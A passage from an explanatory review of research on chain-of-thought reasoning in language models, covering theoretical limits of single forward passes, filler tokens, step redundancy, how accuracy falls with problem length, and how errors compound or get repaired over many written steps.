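Another bound, which Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, depends on no unproved assumption and takes the size of the network into account. For certain tasks that chain *L* steps, it guarantees that an *L*-layer transformer fails if

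*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer, *d* is the number of dimensions and *p* is the number of bits per value. With 32 heads, 128 dimensions and 16 bits, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, the input would then need about 10⁷⁷ tokens before the bound took effect, and each extra layer raises that number enormously. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* uses this bound as motivation but acknowledges that it says nothing about inputs of realistic length.

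The theorems give a good reason why written steps can remove a limit that a larger model would only raise, but they don't specify the number of steps at which a particular model should start to fail.

### How a two-hop answer forms inside a model

Studies of what happens inside trained models bear more directly on the failures that researchers observe. To complete "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder and then from him to his mother. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes two 2024 studies that looked for the intermediate name. Sohee Yang and colleagues found that models identify the singer internally, but found weaker evidence that they then use him for the second step. Eden Biran and colleagues found that the singer's name tends to appear in early layers and the second step takes place in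 later ones.

In one experiment, Biran and colleagues copied a model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the model had often found the intermediate name, but too late for the remaining layers to use it. Writing the name down would have much the same effect, because it would also make the name available to the early layers.

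These findings suggested that each hop occupies its own group of layers. If that were right, dividing a model's total number of layers by the number each hop requires would give the maximum number of hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view using questions with up to four hops.

Researchers tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on questions where each model answered both the full question and all of its parts correctly. They took the internal state at one token and one layer and inserted it into a separate prompt, where the model had to continue a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then described a particular singer, for instance, the state must have contained information about that singer.

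On two-hop questions, Llama 3 followed the expected order. The intermediate name first became readable at the starting name's token, at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer at the question's last token, at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the first intermediate name appeared at layer 5.6 on average but the final answer at layer 4.2, so the model seemed to have the answer before it had completed the first hop.

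GPT-J did not show this reversal on four-hop questions. On average, the first intermediate name appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Only 42 questions qualified for that comparison, compared with 275 for Llama 3. Readings from early layers are also noisy, although Llama 3's reversal remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful readings.

They suggest that early layers retrieve several likely answers from the wording of the question, and that later layers select among them. For example, a question that ends by asking for an official language already makes "English" likely. When they corrupted the early state at the last few tokens, GPT-J became much less likely to give the correct answer, and the effect grew with the number of hops. For Llama 3, corrupting the starting name did more damage, so these early candidates seem to matter less in the stronger model.

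An early guess is consistent with the fixed-depth argument, which limits how many dependent operations fit into one pass but not the order in which names become readable. However, it means that dividing the number of layers by the number of hops won't give a reliable prediction. A model may also answer a four-hop question correctly partly by association, as the missing traces of the film director suggested for two-hop questions.

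### Whether extra tokens help whatever they contain

A chain of thought also gives the model more forward passes and more tokens to compute over. This extra computation might improve accuracy even if the words carried no useful information. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested this explanation and two others by changing the worked examples they gave to LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion).

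In one version, the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. On GSM8K, the models did about as well as when they answered directly. This counts against the idea that extra tokens alone are enough, but an equation is much shorter than a written solution, so the dots gave the models much less extra computation than a real chain of thought would have.

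In another version, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. If worked solutions helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they should have helped here too, but accuracy again stayed close to its level with direct answering. In the last version, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems with one or two steps, where the equation is easy to derive from the question. It helped little on GSM8K, probably because the models needed to reason in words to find the right equation.

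In theory, dots should be less useful than words because their content doesn't depend on any calculation. The model can process a whole row of dots in parallel, and no dot carries a result back to the first layer. Dots therefore let the model do more calculations at the same time, but not more steps in sequence. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows that a transformer with filler tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, as long as the number of tokens grows no faster than some power of the input length.

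The extra room can still help, even when it is filled only with dots. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero modulo 10. It failed without dots and scored 100% with them, because it could use different dots to check different pairs of items at the same time. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that broke the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not have this effect.

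Large models have since become able to benefit from filler without special training, as Gemini 3 Pro's results with a row of numbers showed. Brauer and colleagues found the same in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using prompts that included five solved examples with filler but no reasoning. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In one problem, the equations include ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the solver has to find that da is 81 before it can calculate that 3da − 79 is 164.

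Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help. The gain was much smaller on some tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

Brauer and colleagues then looked at where the intermediate values appeared inside DeepSeek V3. With filler, the values in the equations appeared at successively deeper layers, in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but spread over many tokens. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to give an ordinary single pass more tokens to compute over, whereas written reasoning breaks the problem into several passes. In the addition task, when the model answered wrongly despite the filler, it had usually found both numbers but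 not their sum.

The 2022 result with dots therefore holds for the models of that time but not for all later models. In some current models, extra tokens alone can account for part of the benefit of a chain of thought, especially on problems short enough to fit into one pass, but not for success on problems that need more sequential operations than a pass allows. The content of the steps also matters for statistical reasons. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that worked examples with uninformative intermediate steps can do worse than examples with no intermediate steps.

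### Deleting steps from a finished solution

Removing one step from a model's written solution rarely changes the answer, which is surprising if later steps need the results of earlier ones. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions that four reasoning models had written for GSM8K and MATH problems, deleted one step at a time, and checked whether the remaining text still led to the correct answer. Only 205 of 11,549 deletions changed the answer. The share ranged from zero for DeepSeek-R1 to 8.9% for a Qwen3 model, both on GSM8K.

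This does not mean that the models could have left out more than 90% of their steps. Suppose a model has written down the coin's position after each of eight people. Deleting Ben's line afterward does not change the answer, because the last person's line is still there, but the model used Ben's line to write Carla's. Zhai and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that they measure "informational" and not "computational" redundancy. In another of their tests, the last 5% of a solution by the model QwQ-32B was always enough to recover the answer.

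A step is also not the same as a single inference, because a program divided the text at paragraph breaks and at words such as "So", "Wait" and "However". One step could therefore contain a whole argument, and many steps only repeated or checked earlier ones. In one 86-step DeepSeek-R1 solution, the first step contained everything needed for the answer. The other 85 derived the result again in different ways and considered whether "log" might mean something else.

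Cutting off the end of a solution is a better test of how much writing a model needs, because no later step can reveal the answer. Zhai and colleagues made each model stop after its first step, after its second, and so on, until it gave the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, at least half of the correct solutions needed only the first step. So these models often write far more than they need, at least on problems they can solve.

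Zhai and colleagues did not test answers with no reasoning, so the models may sometimes not have needed even the first step. Some of them were probably solving the problem afresh from the question. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from the same shortened solutions by the Qwen3 model, it needed about two-thirds of each solution on average, while the Qwen3 model itself needed only about 10%.

Harder problems required more written steps. The models needed an average of 1 to 4.5 steps to reach the correct answer on the easiest MATH problems and 16 to 32 on the hardest. In one problem about converting a number to another base, each step used the result of the previous one, and DeepSeek-R1's solution led to the correct answer only when it included all 45 steps.

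## The same problems with and without written steps

If long problems depend on written steps more than short ones do, writing the steps should help more as problems get longer. Few studies have tested this by lengthening one kind of problem both with and without written steps, and most of the early ones put solved examples in the prompt.

### Longer names and longer coin stories

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested this with the last-letter task. Their solved examples all used two-word names, such as "Amy Brown", which gives "yn", but the test also included three- and four-word names. When the examples showed written reasoning, PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved 99% of two-word names, 95% of three-word names and 63% of four-word names. When the examples showed only answers, it solved 7.6% of two-word names and almost none of the longer ones.

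On the coin task, by contrast, the largest PaLM solved nearly every two-person story even when it answered directly, so a test limited to those stories would have shown little benefit from written steps. With three or four people, direct answering failed, while chains of thought still worked, though less reliably than with two.

The decline is harder to interpret because these are few-shot results. A four-word name is longer than a two-word name, but it also looks less like the examples in the prompt. A model that has seen answers only for two-person stories may have picked up a rule that works only for two people. Some of the drop could therefore come from this mismatch rather than from the extra steps.

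Wei and colleagues' arithmetic results are less affected by this problem, although they compare different sets of word problems. With a chain of thought, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 85.6% on one-step problems and 73.7% on multi-step problems, a difference of 12 points, compared with 81 when it answered directly. The largest PaLM had a difference of 52 points when it answered directly and none with a chain of thought, when it scored 94.1% on one-step problems and 94.7% on multi-step problems.

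### Higher, flatter or later

Written steps could raise accuracy by the same amount for problems of every length, make it fall more slowly as problems get longer, or delay the fall. The table applies each change to a hypothetical model whose accuracy, when it answers directly, falls ten points with each additional step a problem needs.

| Number of steps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
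| Direct answering | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised by 20 points | 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Delayed by two steps | 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Half as steep | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

On 14-step problems, the model never succeeds if the curve is delayed by two steps, succeeds one time in five if the curve is raised, and succeeds nearly one time in three if the slope is gentler. The raised and delayed curves are identical up to ten steps, so an experiment that stopped there could not distinguish them.

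The limits of the accuracy scale also cause confusion. At two steps, the raised curve can gain only 10 points before it reaches 100%, while at four steps it gains the full 20. Someone who tested only those two lengths would see the benefit double and might conclude that written steps had made the curve flatter. Between 12 and 14 steps, direct answering loses no accuracy because it is already at the bottom of the scale. The delayed curve loses 10 points over the same range, so writing out steps can appear to make the model more sensitive to length.

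Where guessing can succeed, the floor is chance level instead of zero. In the coin task, direct answering was near the ceiling with two people and fell to about chance with three, so the gap between the curves widened suddenly when the task grew by only one person.

### Last letters at four, eight and twelve words

Two other early experiments covered a wider range of lengths, with 500 word lists per length. *Code Prompting* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly without solved examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested code-davinci-002, also an OpenAI model, with two solved examples, one with a two-word list and one with a three-word list. The table gives the percentage of lists each model solved.

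| Model | Examples | Method | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zero-shot | Direct answering | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zero-shot | "Let's think step by step." | 71.0 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zero-shot | Writes a program, then follows it in writing | 97.2 | 85.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Few-shot | Chain of thought | 94.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 |
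| code-davinci-002 | Few-shot | Direct answering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | Few-shot | Chain of thought | 84.2 | 50.2 | 31.8 |
| code-davinci-002 | Few-shot | Least-to-most | 94.0 | 83.0 | 74.0 |

The zero-shot instruction added 64 points at four words, 26 at eight and almost nothing at twelve, so it delayed the fall in accuracy but did not prevent it. A straight line between the scores for eight and twelve words gives an accuracy of 7.4% at about eleven words, which is about how well GPT-3.5 Turbo did on four words without the instruction. Accuracy with direct answering is so close to zero throughout that these figures don't show how it declines. Most of its fall must have happened on lists of fewer than four words.

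The errors show why the instruction worked less well on longer lists. For "weapon, reasonable, thin, loyalty", the model correctly wrote down *n*, *e*, *n* and *y* on separate lines, but then joined them into "ney" instead of "neny". It found each letter in a separate written step but joined them all in a single step, so a list of twelve words required it to join twelve letters at once.

Least-to-most prompting, introduced by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this. The model first divides the problem into a series of smaller ones, here the first two words, the first three, and so on. It then solves them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. Once it has found that "think, machine" gives "ke", it only has to add *g* for "learning". Accuracy was higher than with an ordinary chain of thought based on the same two lists, and it fell less between four and twelve words, by 20 points compared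 with 52.

Hu and colleagues got nearly the same curve from a different model without solved examples. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a Python program to do the task, then had the model work through the program in writing and print every intermediate value. The program kept the letters found so far and added one at a time, as in least-to-most prompting. When a computer ran the program instead, accuracy was above 99% at every length, so almost all the errors came from carrying out the steps rather than planning them.

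The close match between the two curves suggests that they flattened because each written step was small and constant in size. Other explanations are possible, since a program also gives the model a fixed template to follow. The model sometimes failed even at small steps. Zhou and colleagues read 20 wrong least-to-most solutions for twelve-word lists and found mistakes in joining letters in 19 of them. In a shorter list, the model tried to add *w* to "dte" but got "dte" again.

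Adding more examples helped an ordinary chain of thought only a little. Going from four examples to eight raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 88.6% to 91.0% on four-word lists and from 37.4% to 38.4% on twelve-word lists. The choice of model mattered more, but only on long lists. With four examples, text-davinci-002 scored 87.0% at four words and 14.0% at twelve. Its scores come from only 100 lists per length, but the difference between the models at twelve words is too large to be chance.

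### When dividing the problem is the hard part

The advantage of least-to-most prompting almost disappears on school word problems, which are harder to divide than a list of words. Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems in GSM8K by the number of steps in the expected solution and gave code-davinci-002 one solved two-step problem as an example. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model solved 76.7% of two-step problems, 67.3% of three-step problems, 59.4% of four-step problems and 39.1% of problems with five or more steps. With least-to-most prompting, which here had the model list the smaller questions before answering them, the figures were 74.5%, 68.9%, 59.7% and 45.2%.

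The curve is slightly flatter, falling 29 points instead of 38, and nearly all the benefit comes from the longest problems. The benefit also depended on the short example. When Zhou and colleagues used several longer examples, the two methods scored about the same on GSM8K as a whole, at 68.0% for least-to-most and 68.6% for a chain of thought. They also found that when a person correctly divided up the problems the model had failed, it could solve nearly all of them, so its main difficulty was finding the right steps.

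The GSM8K results do not break down the direct answers by number of steps, so we can't compare accuracy at each step count with and without written reasoning. Overall, the model scored 16.4% when it answered directly without examples and 17.1% with four examples. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored far higher than that even on problems with five or more steps, so the chain of thought must have helped with much more than the easiest problems.

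Written reasoning can also fail to help. In SCAN, another of their tests, a model translates commands into actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes "JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK". On a set of commands with especially long translations, code-davinci-002 scored 16.7% when answering directly, 16.2% with a chain of thought, and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Both written methods used the same 14 examples of how to translate a command, but only least-to-most prompting also showed the model how to break a long command into short ones. A chain of thought may not help if it leaves the hardest part of the problem in one piece.

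### Coins and shuffled objects

In zero-shot tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22.6%, 17.2% and 16.8% on coin stories with three, four and five people when it answered directly, and 86.2%, 71.8% and 67.8% when prompted with "Let's think step by step." The instruction appears to have raised accuracy by 51 to 64 points at all three sizes.

The direct scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, however, so they cannot measure how well the model tracked the coin. Many replies said that the answer was unknown, which Hu and colleagues counted as wrong, because the model had read "flip" as a random toss despite a note that the word meant "reverse". If the baseline is instead taken as 50%, the instruction added 36 points at three people, 22 at four and 18 at five. The benefit shrinks as the story grows with either baseline, but three to five people is too narrow a range to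 show whether the instruction raises accuracy throughout or only delays its fall.

The same misreading caused errors in some of the written solutions. In one, the model correctly kept the coin at heads while two people left it alone, then wrote that the result of the third person's flip could not be known. Each additional person who flips the coin gives the model another chance to make this mistake, which could account for part of the decline. Eight worked examples, all with two people, raised accuracy to at least 99% at every length. The examples showed what "flip" meant, and they counted the flips instead of tracking the coin. Accuracy that close to 100% could hide an effect of length, so the decline may begin beyond five people.

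Worked examples don't always help this much. On two-person coin stories, the largest LaMDA scored 99.6% with one set of written solutions and 71.4% with another by a different member of Wei and colleagues' team. That 28-point difference is larger than the decline from three people to five in the zero-shot test, so two accuracy curves are comparable only if they use the same examples.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that Suzgun and colleagues selected in 2022, includes shuffled-object problems with three, five and seven objects. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), each task comes with two sets of solved examples, one with only answers and one with reasoning. In principle, this allows a few-shot comparison with and without written steps at three lengths. Reasoning let Codex, an OpenAI model for code, beat the average human score on 17 of the 23 tasks.

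But the number of swaps always equals the number of objects, so a longer problem also has more objects to track and more possible answers. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three objects and 14% with seven. A model with 60% accuracy at three objects and 49% at seven is no worse at the longer problems once we correct for guessing. It scores about 0.4 on both by the skill formula that Xu and colleagues used for star-shaped networks.

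*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) avoids this flaw. Its problems always have four letters in four numbered boxes, and only the number of swaps changes, from 2 to 24. There are 300 problems of each length, and the model answers each one both directly and with a chain of thought. It must give the full arrangement, so a random guess is right 1 time in 24 at every length.

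The prompt includes three worked examples, and their format mattered a great deal. In earlier trials with five unnumbered boxes, small models got almost none of their written steps right. The researchers then numbered the boxes and had every line repeat its swap before giving the new arrangement. Without these changes, the experiment would mostly have measured whether a model could keep to the format.

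### Adding up hundreds of numbers

The tests so far stop at a few dozen steps at most. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the longest task that a model could complete in a single reply. They gave it a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99, and asked for the sum of the numbers for a sequence of these words. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the answer for the two words is 57. For each word, the model has to look up a number and add it to the total so far. It doesn't have to plan or remember anything from training.

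When the models had to answer at once, none could add up more than six words correctly at least 80% of the time. These models included DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. With reasoning, the longest sequence at that accuracy was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

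The direct and the reasoning results mostly come from different models, so not all of the difference is due to writing out steps. In a closer comparison, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could do over 100. Extra computation without written steps helped much less. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B produce enough direct answers to use as many tokens as a chain of thought, then took the most common answer. Accuracy rose only slightly.

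The test is few-shot, because the prompt showed a few short sequences with their answers to make the format clear.

The exact lengths are uncertain because Sinha and colleagues ran the largest models on only 20 to 50 sequences to limit costs. The difference between 384 and 432 words therefore means little, but the difference between 432 and 2,176 is much less likely to be due to chance.

#### Whether the sum needs steps in sequence

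A model could look up all the numbers in a long sum in parallel and add them in a few layers, much as it could count coin flips. So, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the theoretical limit on a single forward pass does not explain why models stopped at six words. The models had apparently not learned a parallel method that worked for longer sequences.

Models may also have used shortcuts on the long sequences. A sequence of 2,176 words drawn from a list of 100 contains each word about 22 times, so a model could count the repeats and multiply. GPT-5's limit of 32,000 tokens allowed about 15 per addition, which is enough to write each running total but leaves little room for checking.

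Sinha and colleagues also tried a task that is harder to do in parallel. They replaced the numbers with 2×2 matrices (square tables of four numbers) and asked the models for the product. The order of multiplication matters, as it does with shuffled cups. Even the largest models could not multiply two matrices without reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

This suggests that written steps help, but it does not show that the order of the steps caused the failure. Each step is much bigger than adding one number, because multiplying two matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, most of which a model could do at the same time.

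#### One point on each curve

Finding where accuracy drops to 80% gives only one point on each curve, so it shows that accuracy falls later with reasoning but not how steeply it falls. Suppose a model answering directly is 80% accurate at 4 additions and 20% accurate at 8, and reasoning moves the 80% mark to 104 additions. If reasoning only delayed the fall by 100 additions, accuracy would reach 20% at 108. If it stretched the whole curve by a factor of 26, accuracy would reach 20% at 208, so the fall would be more gradual as well as later. The published single-reply figures fit both possibilities equally well.

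Stretching seems more likely, because longer chains usually give a model more chances to make mistakes, and there is no obvious reason for the mistakes to all begin at the same point. Testing the same models at the lengths where they score 50% and 20% would show whether this is right.

### Reasoning in the direct answers

Comparing two curves also requires that the direct answers contain no written steps. Hu and colleagues only asked the question, and one of the correct "direct" answers they print for the last-letter task reads "n,t,t,r. Therefore, the answer is 'nttr'", which writes out the intermediate results. Their direct score of 7.4% at four words is therefore probably too high. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, counted a reply as wrong when the model wrote "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total belonged.

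This matters more because models write out their reasoning more often on hard questions, even when asked not to. Ariel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how often other models failed it when forced to answer directly. On both GSM8K and a set of competition problems, each 10-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long reply to a request for a direct answer by 1.11. At that rate, a model that writes at length on 35% of the questions that 20% of other models fail would do so on about half of those that 80% fail.

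When a model reasons in answers that are supposed to be direct, its scores can greatly understate both the fall in accuracy on longer problems and the benefit of written steps. Suppose that answers without reasoning are right 60% of the time on short problems and 10% on long ones, while answers with a chain of thought are right 95% and 85% of the time. If the model reasons in 35% of its supposedly direct answers to short problems and 50% of those to long ones, its direct scores will be about 72% and 48%. Accuracy then appears to fall by 25 points instead of 50, and written steps appear to add 38 points on long problems instead of 75.

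Real answers resembled this mixture. On the competition problems, long replies to requests for a direct answer were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced direct answers were correct 17.7% of the time and chains of thought 46.9%.

Solved examples largely suppress this reasoning. On GSM8K, five examples with only answers reduced the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. Few-shot and zero-shot curves for direct answering can therefore differ because the examples stop the model from writing out its reasoning, even if they teach it nothing about the task.

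For strong current models, whether written steps seem to matter can depend on what they are compared with. Ariel and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the competition problems with its reasoning mode switched off. With a chain of thought, it scored 2.7 points higher than when it was asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to. When it was only asked to answer directly, it still wrote at length in 79% of its answers.

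## How errors add up over many written steps

A model that writes out every step doesn't have to solve the whole problem in one forward pass, but its accuracy still falls as problems get longer. The simplest explanation is that each written step has a small chance of being wrong, and one error can make the final answer wrong, as it did at Fidel's turn in the coin problem.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps right with probability

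P(all *n* steps right) = *p*ⁿ

The horizon length for a success level *s* is the number of steps at which this probability falls to *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The table gives the horizon in steps for three success levels.

| Per-step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
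| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that this improvement is hard to see in tests of short problems. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on one-step questions, but it raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

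In the tests on long sums, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 additions at 80% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every addition were equally likely to fail, that would mean about one error in 1,900 additions for Claude 4 Sonnet and about one in 9,800 for GPT-5. Telling two models with such low error rates apart using single additions would take tens of thousands of test questions.

Under the same assumptions, if each step becomes more accurate, the number of steps a model can complete grows by the same factor at every success rate. This stretches the curve of accuracy against steps rather than shifting it.

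*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that the formula requires every step to have the same chance of failing, failures to be independent, and the final answer to be right exactly when every step is right. Real models violate all of these conditions to some degree.

### Later steps are less accurate

To test whether per-step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues split the running sum into turns. In each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number, and replied with the new total. It gave each total without reasoning first, but all its earlier totals stayed in the conversation, forming a long written chain with one addition per step.

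The experiment ran 100 sequences on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Qwen3-32B lasted longest, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Over long conversations, the models could look up numbers and add pairs of unrelated numbers almost perfectly, but they got slowly worse when they had to add each number to a running total.

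#### Planting mistakes in the history

To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier totals were right, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation itself reduced their accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfect when all the earlier totals were right.

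Planted errors lowered the accuracy of all these models, including the largest, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because a list full of wrong totals makes another wrong total a more likely continuation. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) describes a related mismatch between training, where a model predicts each step from correct earlier steps, and use, where it has to continue from its own earlier steps.

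Sinha and colleagues told Gemma 3 models to "think step by step before answering" and showed them worked examples, but accuracy still fell as the researchers planted more errors. This happened even when the researchers generated written reasoning to go with the planted totals. Histories with planted errors are hard to construct fairly, because a wrong total below correct reasoning tests how a model handles a contradiction.

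When Qwen3 models had their built-in reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. It may also be that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. Limiting the number of past turns in the input also helped Gemma 3 12B when it answered without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. This limit suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, better than a problem that needs facts from much earlier.

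The effect may also occur outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents, which are systems that let a model take a series of actions. They judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is loose because it is often unclear which action in a run was the first mistake.

#### The same steps inside a longer problem

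Reasoning models can resist planted errors and still lose accuracy as problems get longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by one coefficient and add another. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model tried each version eight times.

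The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. In a later experiment, among runs that were correct up to step 18, the model made an error in steps 19 to 24 about 2% of the time when these were the last steps, compared with 13% when more followed.

Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao supplied 48 pairs of coefficients but asked for only 24 results, the model did almost as badly on those steps as when it had to produce all 48. In another model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the difference. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate fell back to about its level on short problems.

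The second half of a long problem was also much harder than the first. If the halves were equally hard, a model that completed the first half 70% of the time would complete the whole problem 49% of the time. In the experiment with 573 successes at the halfway point, the share of complete solutions was about 50 percentage points lower than this rule predicts, so hardly any runs got all 48 steps right.

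### Noticing and repairing mistakes

A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In the coin problem, a second mistake can cancel the first by turning the coin back to the correct side. If the model writes the wrong side with probability *e* at each step, the final position is right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which happens with probability

(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2

If the model makes one mistake per hundred steps, then in a story with 69 people it gets every line right half the time but the final answer right 62% of the time, because a second mistake can cancel the first. On very long stories, its final-answer accuracy approaches 50%, not zero. In a running sum, a second mistake would rarely cancel the first exactly.

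Deliberate repair could help more. If a model repairs half of its mistakes before they affect the answer, its effective error rate halves, and a 50% horizon of 69 steps becomes about 138. If it repairs nine in ten, the horizon is almost 700. Performance on long problems therefore depends on the share of mistakes that a model repairs, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers without outside feedback. The models were poor at correcting their reasoning, and sometimes did worse afterward.

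*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models correct errors while still writing an answer, rather than when reviewing a finished one, by planting errors in partly written solutions. Without being told to check anything, models could recover from some of these errors and reach the right answer, though they commonly missed simple ones. A different model had written the planted errors, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

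Small models seem to have the most difficulty with detecting mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on more than 15,000 chains of thought. The models rarely stopped to correct an error on their own, but inserting an expression of uncertainty into the text made them more likely to abandon the faulty reasoning. They also had difficulty repairing errors, and solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error was pointed out.

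In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of thought and trained models to recognize and correct them. The models did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it in the correction. The artificial mistakes differed from the ones the models made themselves. Reinforcement learning avoids this difference because the model practises on its own output, which may be why reasoning models are better at recovering from errors.

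Extra checking can also reduce accuracy. When Sinha and colleagues told Gemma 3 models to verify the running total at every turn, accuracy improved early on, but the checks filled up the available context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

These studies show that some models repair some of their own mistakes, so a formula in which every mistake makes the final answer wrong predicts too low an accuracy for those models. None of the studies measures what share of its mistakes a leading model repairs over a long chain of steps.

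### Mistakes with a shared cause

The formula also assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error, but a model may fail at one particular step almost every time and at the others almost never. Suppose a problem has 100 steps, and the model always gets the same one wrong and the rest right. Its average per-step accuracy is 99%, so the formula gives a 37% chance of success, but the model never succeeds.

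In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a similar pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for each move separately. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces on each side, it failed more than half the time on a few moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks.

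The hard moves differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone did not make them hard. Another model might get past a move where o4-mini is stuck.

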